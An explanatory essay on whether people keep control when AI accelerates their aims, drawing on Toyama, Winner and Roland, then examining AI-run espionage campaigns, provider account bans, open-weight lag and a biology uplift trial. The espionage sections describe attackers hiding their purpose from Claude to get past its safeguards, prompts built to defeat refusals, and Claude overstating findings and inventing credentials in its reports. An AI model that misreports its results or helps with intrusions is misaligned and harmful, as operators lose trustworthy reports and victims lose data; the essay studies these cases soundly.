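# Do people still control outcomes when AI speeds up what they choose to do?

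## What the question asks, and what counts as control

People often use artificial intelligence (AI) to do faster what they had already decided to do. Whether they still control the outcomes is a question for AI governance, and philosophers of technology have studied older versions of it for decades. Many hold that AI is a tool like any other, so control stays with whoever chooses to use it. Others reply that AI also changes what people want, which options they see, who approves an act, and the combined effect of millions of separate choices. The two camps disagree about some of the facts, but they also mean different things by "control", as an everyday case shows.

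A woman looking for work as an accountant has picked five vacancies. Writing the letters used to take her a week of evenings. Now she asks an AI assistant for drafts, reads them, corrects a date and sends them the same night. She is in control in the sense that she wanted to send five letters and did. But every draft opened with her years in payroll, and she kept that opening because it was already there. The next month she lets the software send applications while she sleeps, so she cannot stop a letter that lists a certificate she does not hold. Meanwhile, most of the other applicants have bought the same software, and employers receive so many fluent letters that hers gets less attention than the clumsy one she wrote by hand last year. People who disagree about whether she is in control may both be right, because they may be thinking of different things, her letters or the job market.

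### The amplification thesis

Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft Research India and had watched many technology projects fail, developed the tool view most fully. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he asked why computers brought into poor communities sometimes did visible good but more often did very little. He answered that technology multiplies the intentions and abilities that people and institutions already have, and adds nothing of its own. The *amplification thesis*, in the general form that matters for AI, is the claim that a technology enlarges the effect of people's existing aims and abilities and leaves the choice of aims to them.

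An invented example shows the difference between multiplying and adding. Suppose one school teaches well and scores 10, while another struggles and scores 2. If laptops add 5 points to each score, the schools end at 15 and 7, and the weaker one has caught up considerably in relative terms. If laptops multiply each score by 1.5, the schools end at 15 and 3, and the gap grows from 8 points to 12. Multiplying also leaves a score of 0 unchanged and makes a negative score more negative, so an official who wants bribes collects more of them.

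Toyama expects technology to widen gaps more than a uniform multiplier would, for three reasons. Richer people have better access, since equipment costs money to buy and maintain and companies design it for customers who can pay. They also have more capacity to use it. If a university researcher and a poor farmer each had the same connected PC and 24 hours to raise money for charity, the researcher would raise more because of education and contacts alone. Finally, people differ in motivation, and surveys of villages with a shared PC found young men mostly playing games and watching films. Toyama doesn't criticise them for this, and points out that well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings asking their phones for career advice either.

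His main evidence comes from telecentres, rooms with internet-connected PCs that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages to speed development. Backers expected distance education and telemedicine, and one paper suggested that incomes could double. There were successes, including a farmer in south India who saved an okra crop worth over a hundred dollars after a video call with a university expert. But most telecentres never covered their running costs, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them, and having one capable, motivated person was the best predictor of success. Toyama concedes that the research on telecentres is limited in rigour and scale. The finding may also be circular, because managers may be judged capable only after their centres have prospered.

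Toyama later called the idea the law of amplification in his book *Geek Heresy* (2015). Newport's *Technology Alone Won't Make You Better at What You Do* quotes the book's comparison of technology to a lever. Toyama told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that good, committed organisations had made their projects work and that dysfunctional ones had failed however good the equipment was. His comments to strategy+business bear most directly on control. He said that powerful technologies work in exactly the direction people point them, so human judgment matters more as the technology improves.

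In 2011 Toyama proposed a test of his law. The world then had over 5 billion active mobile phone accounts, and estimates put more than 90 per cent of its population within range of a tower, so unequal access was explaining less and less. If the law holds, he wrote, phones will continue to benefit richer and more powerful people most unless somebody also invests heavily in human abilities and institutions. A region where phones alone narrowed the gap between rich and poor, with schools and government no better than before, would count against this prediction. *Geek Heresy*, a talk abstract from the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values, offers looser evidence. In it, Toyama observes that four decades of digital innovation in America did not reduce the poverty rate, while inequality soared. This fits his law, but it fits equally well with the view that digital technology reshaped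 the economy for the worse, which is close to what his opponents believe.

Toyama's own paper contains more awkward evidence. It reports studies in which cable television empowered rural women in India and programmes with urban values shifted attitudes in the countryside. It also describes a charity that runs soap operas to influence birth rates. If a technology can change what people want, it does more than amplify aims they already have. A defender can answer that television amplified the broadcasters' aims. That may well be true, but the thesis then says only that technology amplifies somebody's aims, and it no longer implies that the viewer controls the outcome. The thesis also becomes hard to refute, because for almost any outcome one can find a person who intended something like it. Toyama seems to have recognised some of this, since he closes by asking whether the notion of amplification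 itself needs adjusting.

AI challenges a different part of the law. Toyama denies that technology can substitute for missing ability, but a system that drafts a competent letter for someone who could not have written one looks like a counterexample. People have to measure case by case how much more a person can do with AI than without it, an increase called *uplift*.

### Technology that nobody steers

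In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the opposite tradition. He used "autonomous technology" as a label for every view that technology has slipped out of human control, and he knew how odd such views sound. He did not think that machines have a will. He compared the situation to a car that still has somebody at the wheel, but in which the relation between car and driver is no longer the one people expect when they use a tool.

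His best illustration comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips, and the herders soon saw its uses. With snowmobiles they could finish the yearly roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to the animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the snowmobile chases strained pregnant females. Machines and fuel cost cash, so many families sold their reindeer and left herding. A highly egalitarian society became hierarchical very quickly.

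The Skolts controlled only part of this outcome. They knowingly bought the snowmobiles to herd faster, and they did herd faster, but nobody chose the other changes that followed. Toyama's law explains part of this well, since the families who quickly mastered the machines and the money economy came out ahead. It explains less well why the whole community ended up with a social order that no family had chosen. A single community is limited evidence, and Pelto found that neither technology nor culture was enough to explain the changes, partly because individual herders responded so differently.

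Winner calls the general pattern *technological drift*. People adopt many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. Drift is a particular problem for democracies, which rely on people to organise in defence of their interests. People who do not yet know that a new technology threatens their interests will not campaign about it, and by the time they know, the change may be irreversible. Winner rejects the reply that "we" chose all this, writing that when an oil tanker breaks up on the rocks, most of us "do not remember having been consulted".

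Winner's second idea, *reverse adaptation*, challenges the part of the amplification thesis that leaves aims with people. He argues that people adjust their aims to suit the means available. American colleges used computer-scored entrance tests to measure what pupils had learned. The machines could read only pencil marks in boxes, so pupils practised filling in boxes, and an official of the testing organisation relayed teachers' warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it. The schools had wanted a convenient way to check that pupils were educated, but after some years their idea of an educated pupil shifted towards what the tests could measure.

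According to *Reframing Technocracy*, an essay on the book, Winner thought the most crucial question was *what* governs, whereas political theorists usually ask who governs. He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail no matter who holds office.

Winner quotes a serious objection to talking this way. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, held that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Anyone who blames the system stops looking for the people who run it. Winner gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as part of his excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse and admits that his own approach is one-sided. So if a theory of lost control is false, it does harm by helping the people who made the decisions avoid blame.

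### The open door, and what determinism means

Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, stands between these positions. In *War and Technology*, Roland (2009) borrows the medievalist Lynn White Jr.'s image that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. White applied it to the stirrup, which he argued let an armoured rider put the force of his horse behind a lance. The stirrup was a catalyst for feudalism in one particular society, but elsewhere it might have led to something else. Roland adds that between the world wars every major power had access to the aeroplane, but Britain and the United States, at some distance from their likely enemies, developed strategic bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters.

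Roland opposes *technological determinism*, which in its strong form holds that technology drives society down a path that people cannot alter. Hardly anyone defends that view, and people mostly use the word as an accusation. Roland calls determinism a red herring, and in *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020) he concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that technologies push societies in some directions more than others, with a strength that depends on circumstances.

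One such circumstance is the scale at which someone looks. A visitor who spent a winter with one Skolt family would have seen people arguing over whether to buy a snowmobile, and would have concluded that they had a choice. Someone comparing the region before and after the 1960s would have seen a change sweep over everyone, and that description of the same events would be correct too.

Competition matters at least as much. Roland reports that when chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states either adopted them or ceased to compete in war. Every king was free to refuse, but those who did dropped out of the contest, so eventually the major powers all used chariots, whatever their rulers would have preferred. Someone who knew only that chariots won battles, and nothing about the kings, could have predicted fairly well how armies would look a century later. The pressure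 did not last forever. Egypt and the Hittites sent an estimated 5,000 chariots into the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, but within about a hundred years the chariot had lost its dominance, for reasons historians still dispute.

Roland extends White's image of the door in a way that brings him closer to Winner than the tone of his essay suggests. People invent technologies as well as adopt them, so those who want to go through a door may pay others to open it, and those who know how to open doors may entice others through. Roland has the military-industrial complex in mind. He writes that such an arrangement can sustain itself until the people in it reach places that they would not otherwise have chosen and that do not serve their interests. He insists that the causes are political and economic, not technological. That correction is important for historians, but it is less reassuring about whether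 people are in control, because everyone in his account chose freely and still ended up with a bad outcome.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The same difficulty arose in AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that analysts were sorting harms from AI into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that some of the largest dangers fit neither category, and proposed a third, *structural risk*, which is harm that comes from the incentives and situation in which many actors use AI, with no malicious user and no malfunction.

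They illustrate structural causes with the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. The trains ran as intended, and no one misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that there was one.

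The categories differ in whether one person could have changed the risk by acting differently. Without the faker's motive or his software, the fake video would not appear, and if the engineer were more careful, the car would be less likely to crash. In cases of misuse and accidents, then, it is useful to learn that someone chose the action, because that person could have made the harm less likely. In a structural case, Zwetsloot and Dafoe say, the risk would stay basically the same if any one agent changed course. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. People still make choices at every step of a structural case, but knowing that gives an investigator almost no help in preventing similar harm.

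Real events can be hard to classify as the result of either pressure or choice. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to argue for looking at incentives, and it is a good example. The pressure explains why the engineers were likely to switch the brake off, but they still made that choice, and a single engineer who left it on might have saved a life.

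Their military examples fit the category better. AI might allow a state to track another's hidden missiles and submarines. The other state would then doubt its ability to strike back after an attack, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to strike first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A nuclear war could begin that way without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would go down the path of autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was losing to opponents who operated "at machine speed". If two rivals both adopt this restrained-sounding policy, and neither can see clearly what the other is building, suspicion on either side is enough to start both down that path.

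### Individual and collective control

This suggests distinguishing two kinds of control. *Individual control* is a person's power to get the result they intend from their own act. *Collective control* is the power of a group or society to steer the combined result of its members' acts. People can have much of one kind and little of the other, and a simple calculation about the accountants shows how.

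Suppose 200 accountants are competing for 50 vacancies, and each writes 5 letters by hand. That makes 1,000 letters, or 20 per vacancy. For simplicity, assume that all letters are equally good and each employer makes one offer at random. Each applicant can then expect 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 offers. Now one of them gets an AI assistant and sends 25 letters in the time that 5 used to take. The average rises only to 20.4 letters per vacancy, so she can expect 25/20.4, or roughly 1.2 offers. The other 199 notice, get assistants too, and also send 25 letters each. Employers now have five times as much to read, with 5,000 letters in total, or 100 per vacancy. Each applicant can expect 25/100 = 0.25 offers, the same as at the start.

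Every applicant has individual control, since each decided to send 25 letters and did. But none of them wanted the total, and none can improve matters by going back to the old way. An applicant who returns to 5 letters while the rest send 25 can expect about 0.05 offers, a fifth of what she had before. A rule would help, such as a limit of five applications each on the site where employers advertise, but it needs a body with the authority to make it and the means to enforce it. The accountants have some collective control if such a body exists, and none otherwise.

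The example was designed to produce its result. If the assistants also steered applicants towards posts that suited them, the overall outcome might be better than before. Whether separate choices add up to something good or bad depends on the particular case, and can't be determined by looking only at individual choosers.

### Four questions

The accountant's evening raised four separate questions about control, which also apply to other cases where people use AI to speed up what they choose to do. A reassuring answer to one question doesn't guarantee reassuring answers to the others.

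1. *Whose aim is it?* The amplification thesis depends on this one, since a person who faithfully carries out an aim that came from elsewhere has gained speed and lost some of her say.
2. *Who set the options?* People choose among the things that reach them, so whoever draws up the shortlist can shape the outcome without making the final choice, a form of influence known as *agenda control*.
3. *Could a person have stopped or changed the act in time?* Many organisations require a human signature and take it as proof of control, but if the signer lacked the time, the information or the freedom to decide otherwise, the signature is only a *nominal approval*.
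4. *Is the total result acceptable to the people it affects, and can they reverse it?* Acts that are harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody wanted, and people who can still undo a bad result have kept more control than people who cannot, which is why the possibility of *gradual disempowerment*, a slow and lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces people in running economies, states and culture, belongs under this question.

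## An espionage campaign in which people chose the targets and AI did most of the work

Spies usually know what they want before they start, so the amplification thesis should hold up well in espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed a hacking campaign in which, by its account, people picked the victims and Claude did most of the work of getting in. Anthropic labeled the group behind it GTG-1002. The group depended on a model that ran on Anthropic's own servers, so the company had some control over how far the attackers got.

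### What Anthropic reported

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic gave no exact number and named no victims.

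The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. They hid the purpose of the work from the model. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People chose the target, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take and keep.

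In one example from the report, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours on finding a way in, and the operator took 2 to 10 minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. In another, the AI worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person then reviewed the results for 5 to 20 minutes. Someone who has 10 minutes to review 4 hours of work has to rely on the AI's summary, so the AI influenced these decisions even though a person made them.

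In its summaries, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented some public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which used up part of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The checking also casts some doubt on the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Anthropic could see what its own model did, and it inferred the rest from the pace and volume of requests. If an operator spent an afternoon finding out that a password was fictitious, the work would leave little trace in Claude's records, so the human share may well have been larger than Anthropic thought.

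### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers quickly criticised the report. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

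Others questioned the motive or the attribution. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He meant that established companies were using the scare to get rules that suit them. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* appeared. In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's openness but wanted to know how it had identified the group and which agencies were on the list.

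Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. That description fits if human involvement is measured in keystrokes, but people still decided who would be attacked. A year later Rohit Nambiar, an analyst at Google, still saw no evidence of hacking with no human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

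Anthropic corrected one error the day after publication. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Ten months later, Anthropic came closer to meeting the main complaint. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, supplies indicators of compromise, and points to a separate Microsoft report on a method the group used. So Anthropic can publish evidence that outsiders can check, but this evidence concerns a different group. For GTG-1002, the public still has only Anthropic's word, and Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful and its security team is alert.

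### Intrusions with better evidence

The cases from 2026 are easier to check, because much of the evidence comes from people other than the AI provider. Many involve ARTEX, free software for testing a network's defences, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one and sets a goal. AI agents then plan and carry out the steps.

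In October the security company CrowdStrike found a Chinese espionage group, which it tracks as Vapor Panda, using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered, in which the operator steps in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. Anthropic had reported much the same division of labour, but this time there is a written record of the operator's instructions. CrowdStrike also published traces for other defenders to look for.

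It is less clear how many of the attacks worked. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The company then told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports both figures. The larger one includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence, and the company sells protection against such attacks, so nine is the safer figure.

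In another case, Microsoft accused a different Chinese group, Storm-0940, of using ARTEX to compromise the backup service of the IT company ConnectWise, and then trying to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft said most of the attempts failed. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that ConnectWise's chief executive accepted that a China-aligned group was responsible, while China's embassy rejected the allegation.

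Lone attackers have worked in a similar way. Researchers at the security firm Gambit traced the theft of hundreds of millions of citizens' records from nine Mexican government agencies to one person. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies* reports their estimate that Claude Code generated and executed about 75 per cent of the commands run on the victims' machines. CrowdStrike attributed a series of thefts from South Korean financial firms to a hacker who was probably a Chinese speaker working alone for money. He had left his AI session histories in an open directory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

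In December 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials suspected Chinese hackers of using ARTEX in breaches of systems connected to the FBI and other agencies. This is the most prominent allegation, but also among the least certain. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that investigators had not yet established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, and that China denied involvement.

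Investigators have now found several attackers for whom a model did this much of the work, so Tentler's doubt that a model could do so is much harder to maintain. But none of this proves that Anthropic described GTG-1002 correctly.

### More targets for the same team

Most of the people who studied these attacks describe amplification without using the word. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Korean journalists that the main threat was the speed and scale of existing methods. Vapor Panda had been capable for years. AI reduced the human labour it needed for each target, so the same people could go after more targets.

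Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has 1,000 working hours and needs 100 hours per target without AI. It can attempt 10 targets. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, each target needs 20 human hours and the team can attempt 50. If AI does 90 per cent, each target needs 10 human hours and the team can attempt 100. In general, the number of targets is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the work that AI does, so going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the number of targets the team can attempt.

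Errors quickly reduce the gain. If the AI's false findings add 10 hours of checking per target, the team in the 90 per cent case can attempt only 50 targets instead of 100. More attempts also don't necessarily lead to more break-ins. If half of the manual attempts succeed but only one in ten of the AI-assisted ones do, the team gets into 5 organisations either way, but with AI it has to attack 50 organisations instead of 10.

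The illustration assumes that each hour of AI work replaces an hour of human work, but an AI agent may try many things that a sensible hacker would skip. Meyers told CyberScoop that manual hacking typically involved up to 40 commands an hour, while hacking with ARTEX could involve more than 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many commands, but nobody has shown that the amount of stolen information rises in proportion.

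Vapor Panda's aims may also have changed as AI reduced the work involved. In its first campaign with AI tools, the group extended its targeting to the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence sectors. Winner's reverse adaptation would explain this, because targets that were not worth the trouble become worth it once they take little effort to attack. But the group's superiors may have given it new orders. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, says in Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* that China's security services already have a long list of targets and are often among the first to take up a better tool. If he is right, ARTEX let them work further down a list that people had already written. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case a person chose the targets.

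The lone attackers pose a different problem for Toyama's claim that technology cannot substitute for missing ability. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. If so, AI supplies some of the skill as well as the speed, and more people can do serious damage. Criminal cases can't show how much AI helped, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without it.

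### The AI company as a control point

A government that wanted to hack more organisations used to need more hackers, and a foreign company could not dismiss them. GTG-1002 got most of its labour from Claude, so Anthropic could cut off that labour by looking for signs of hacking in the requests that reached its servers and closing the accounts that sent them. It did so over about ten days, while it warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

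However, banning an account doesn't undo the harm already done. Some of GTG-1002's intrusions succeeded before the ban, and there are signs that the group passed its access to other teams. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. In one criminal operation that Anthropic described in September 2026, the attackers stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks.

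A provider can act earlier by limiting who gets a capability. OpenAI did this with its model GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had put at that level. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only the general goal. The second condition takes the division of labour in GTG-1002 further, since the person would contribute only the goal.

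OpenAI therefore planned to release Astra widely but to limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. It also trained the ordinary version to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still try again after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones attract attention, so refusals work best when the provider also monitors accounts and closes them.

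Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that the restriction's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also set the threshold, judged that Astra met it, and decides who counts as a defender. This gives a private company a lot of control over what others can do, but it isn't collective control. Rules about users also don't cover break-ins that no person ordered, and OpenAI added separate monitoring for those.

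### Models that anyone can download

A provider can withhold a model only if it keeps the model on its own servers. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify a copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that publication is permanent. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people with the parameters can often remove the model's trained refusals.

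Restricting a model's release therefore mostly delays wider access to similar capabilities, and AISI tried to measure that delay. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It estimated that the open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, whereas AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

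The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on these tasks, and V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. The second uses simulated company networks, including one with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not even among the best of its time, so the upper end of the estimate understates how far behind it is. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face.

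*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for one of the models, putting GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

The GTG-1002 attackers used an older Claude model than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, two months after it detected the campaign. By June 2026, anyone could download a model that performed like Opus 4.5 on AISI's tests. If the same lag applied to Astra, open-weight models would catch up with it between January and April 2027. AISI warns against projecting the lag forward, because closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open models may not match them as quickly.

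Attackers have already begun to move to Chinese models. In July 2026 Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) still found hackers more likely to use Claude than open-source models. But Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in November the FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common choice in the attackers' copies of ARTEX that investigators had analysed. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the bureau attributed this to low cost, sufficient ability and a lack of visible safeguards. Meyers thought that Vapor Panda might have run its models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. If so, no provider could have seen the requests. If the group used DeepSeek's own service instead, DeepSeek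 could have stopped it, but only if it was willing to check the requests.

ARTEX was just as hard to withdraw. Its developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

Network defenders still have an advantage for now, because ARTEX by default makes no attempt to hide its activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed", but expects this may change once someone builds a stealthier one. The police can also act, at least within their own borders. South Korean officers arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, as iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports.

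### The four questions

The operators of GTG-1002 set its aim, along with the Chinese state if Anthropic's attribution is right. The operators also drew up the list of targets, but within each intrusion the AI largely determined which options they saw, and some of those options were fictitious. They could have stopped at any of their four to six decisions. Anthropic could also stop them, and did, but too late for a handful of the victims, and it could not have done so if they had used a downloaded model. The result was unacceptable to the organisations that lost data, and they cannot reverse it, because changing stolen passwords does not retrieve copied files.

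## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology

Randomised trials can measure uplift more directly than criminal cases can. Researchers give AI to some people and not to others, then compare the results. In the summer of 2025, a team in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a trial in a biology laboratory with 153 people who had almost no experience. The team wanted to know whether AI would help them do the kinds of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists use these methods to study disease and develop gene therapies, but someone who mastered them could also try to make something dangerous.

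### The trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all the volunteers a four-hour course in using AI, then randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including search engines, textbooks and videos, but not AI. The other 77 could use the same internet resources and also the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

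The volunteers then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a harmless type that gene therapists use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

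Only nine people completed all three tasks, four in the AI group (5.2 per cent of that group) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

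But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful technique. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of the AI's help, and people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

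### What nine successes can and cannot show

The success rate was 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without it, a ratio of 0.79. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent and the ratio 1.18.

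The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on results this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

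The result is still informative about large effects. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group, about 21 people, would finish, but four did. Bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the results, according to Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

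Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the volunteers' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (Its upper end matches that of the earlier interval, which was for completing all three tasks, by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

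It is harder to say how far this applies outside the laboratory. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and simplified some tasks and separated them from one another, so a real attempt would be harder. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, and might learn to use AI better than the volunteers, 40 per cent of whom never showed a model a photograph of their work. Righetti thinks such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, although the volunteers who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

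The models have also changed. Four new ones came out while the trial was running, and no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later studies. Righetti would like a new round about every six months. The first took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He considers that affordable and thinks it is harder to find people who can run a trial well.

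### Who gains most

If AI multiplies the abilities people already have, as Toyama's law implies, skilled biologists should gain a lot from it and beginners very little. The trial's results loosely fit this prediction. The clearest gain was in growing cells, which more than half the beginners managed even without AI, and there was no visible gain in the full sequence, which hardly anyone could complete. But when so few people succeed, even a large multiple is hard to see. Hong and colleagues also found no sign that volunteers with more experience of biology gained more from AI in growing cells. This would count against the law if the volunteers had varied more in experience, but nearly all of them had very little.

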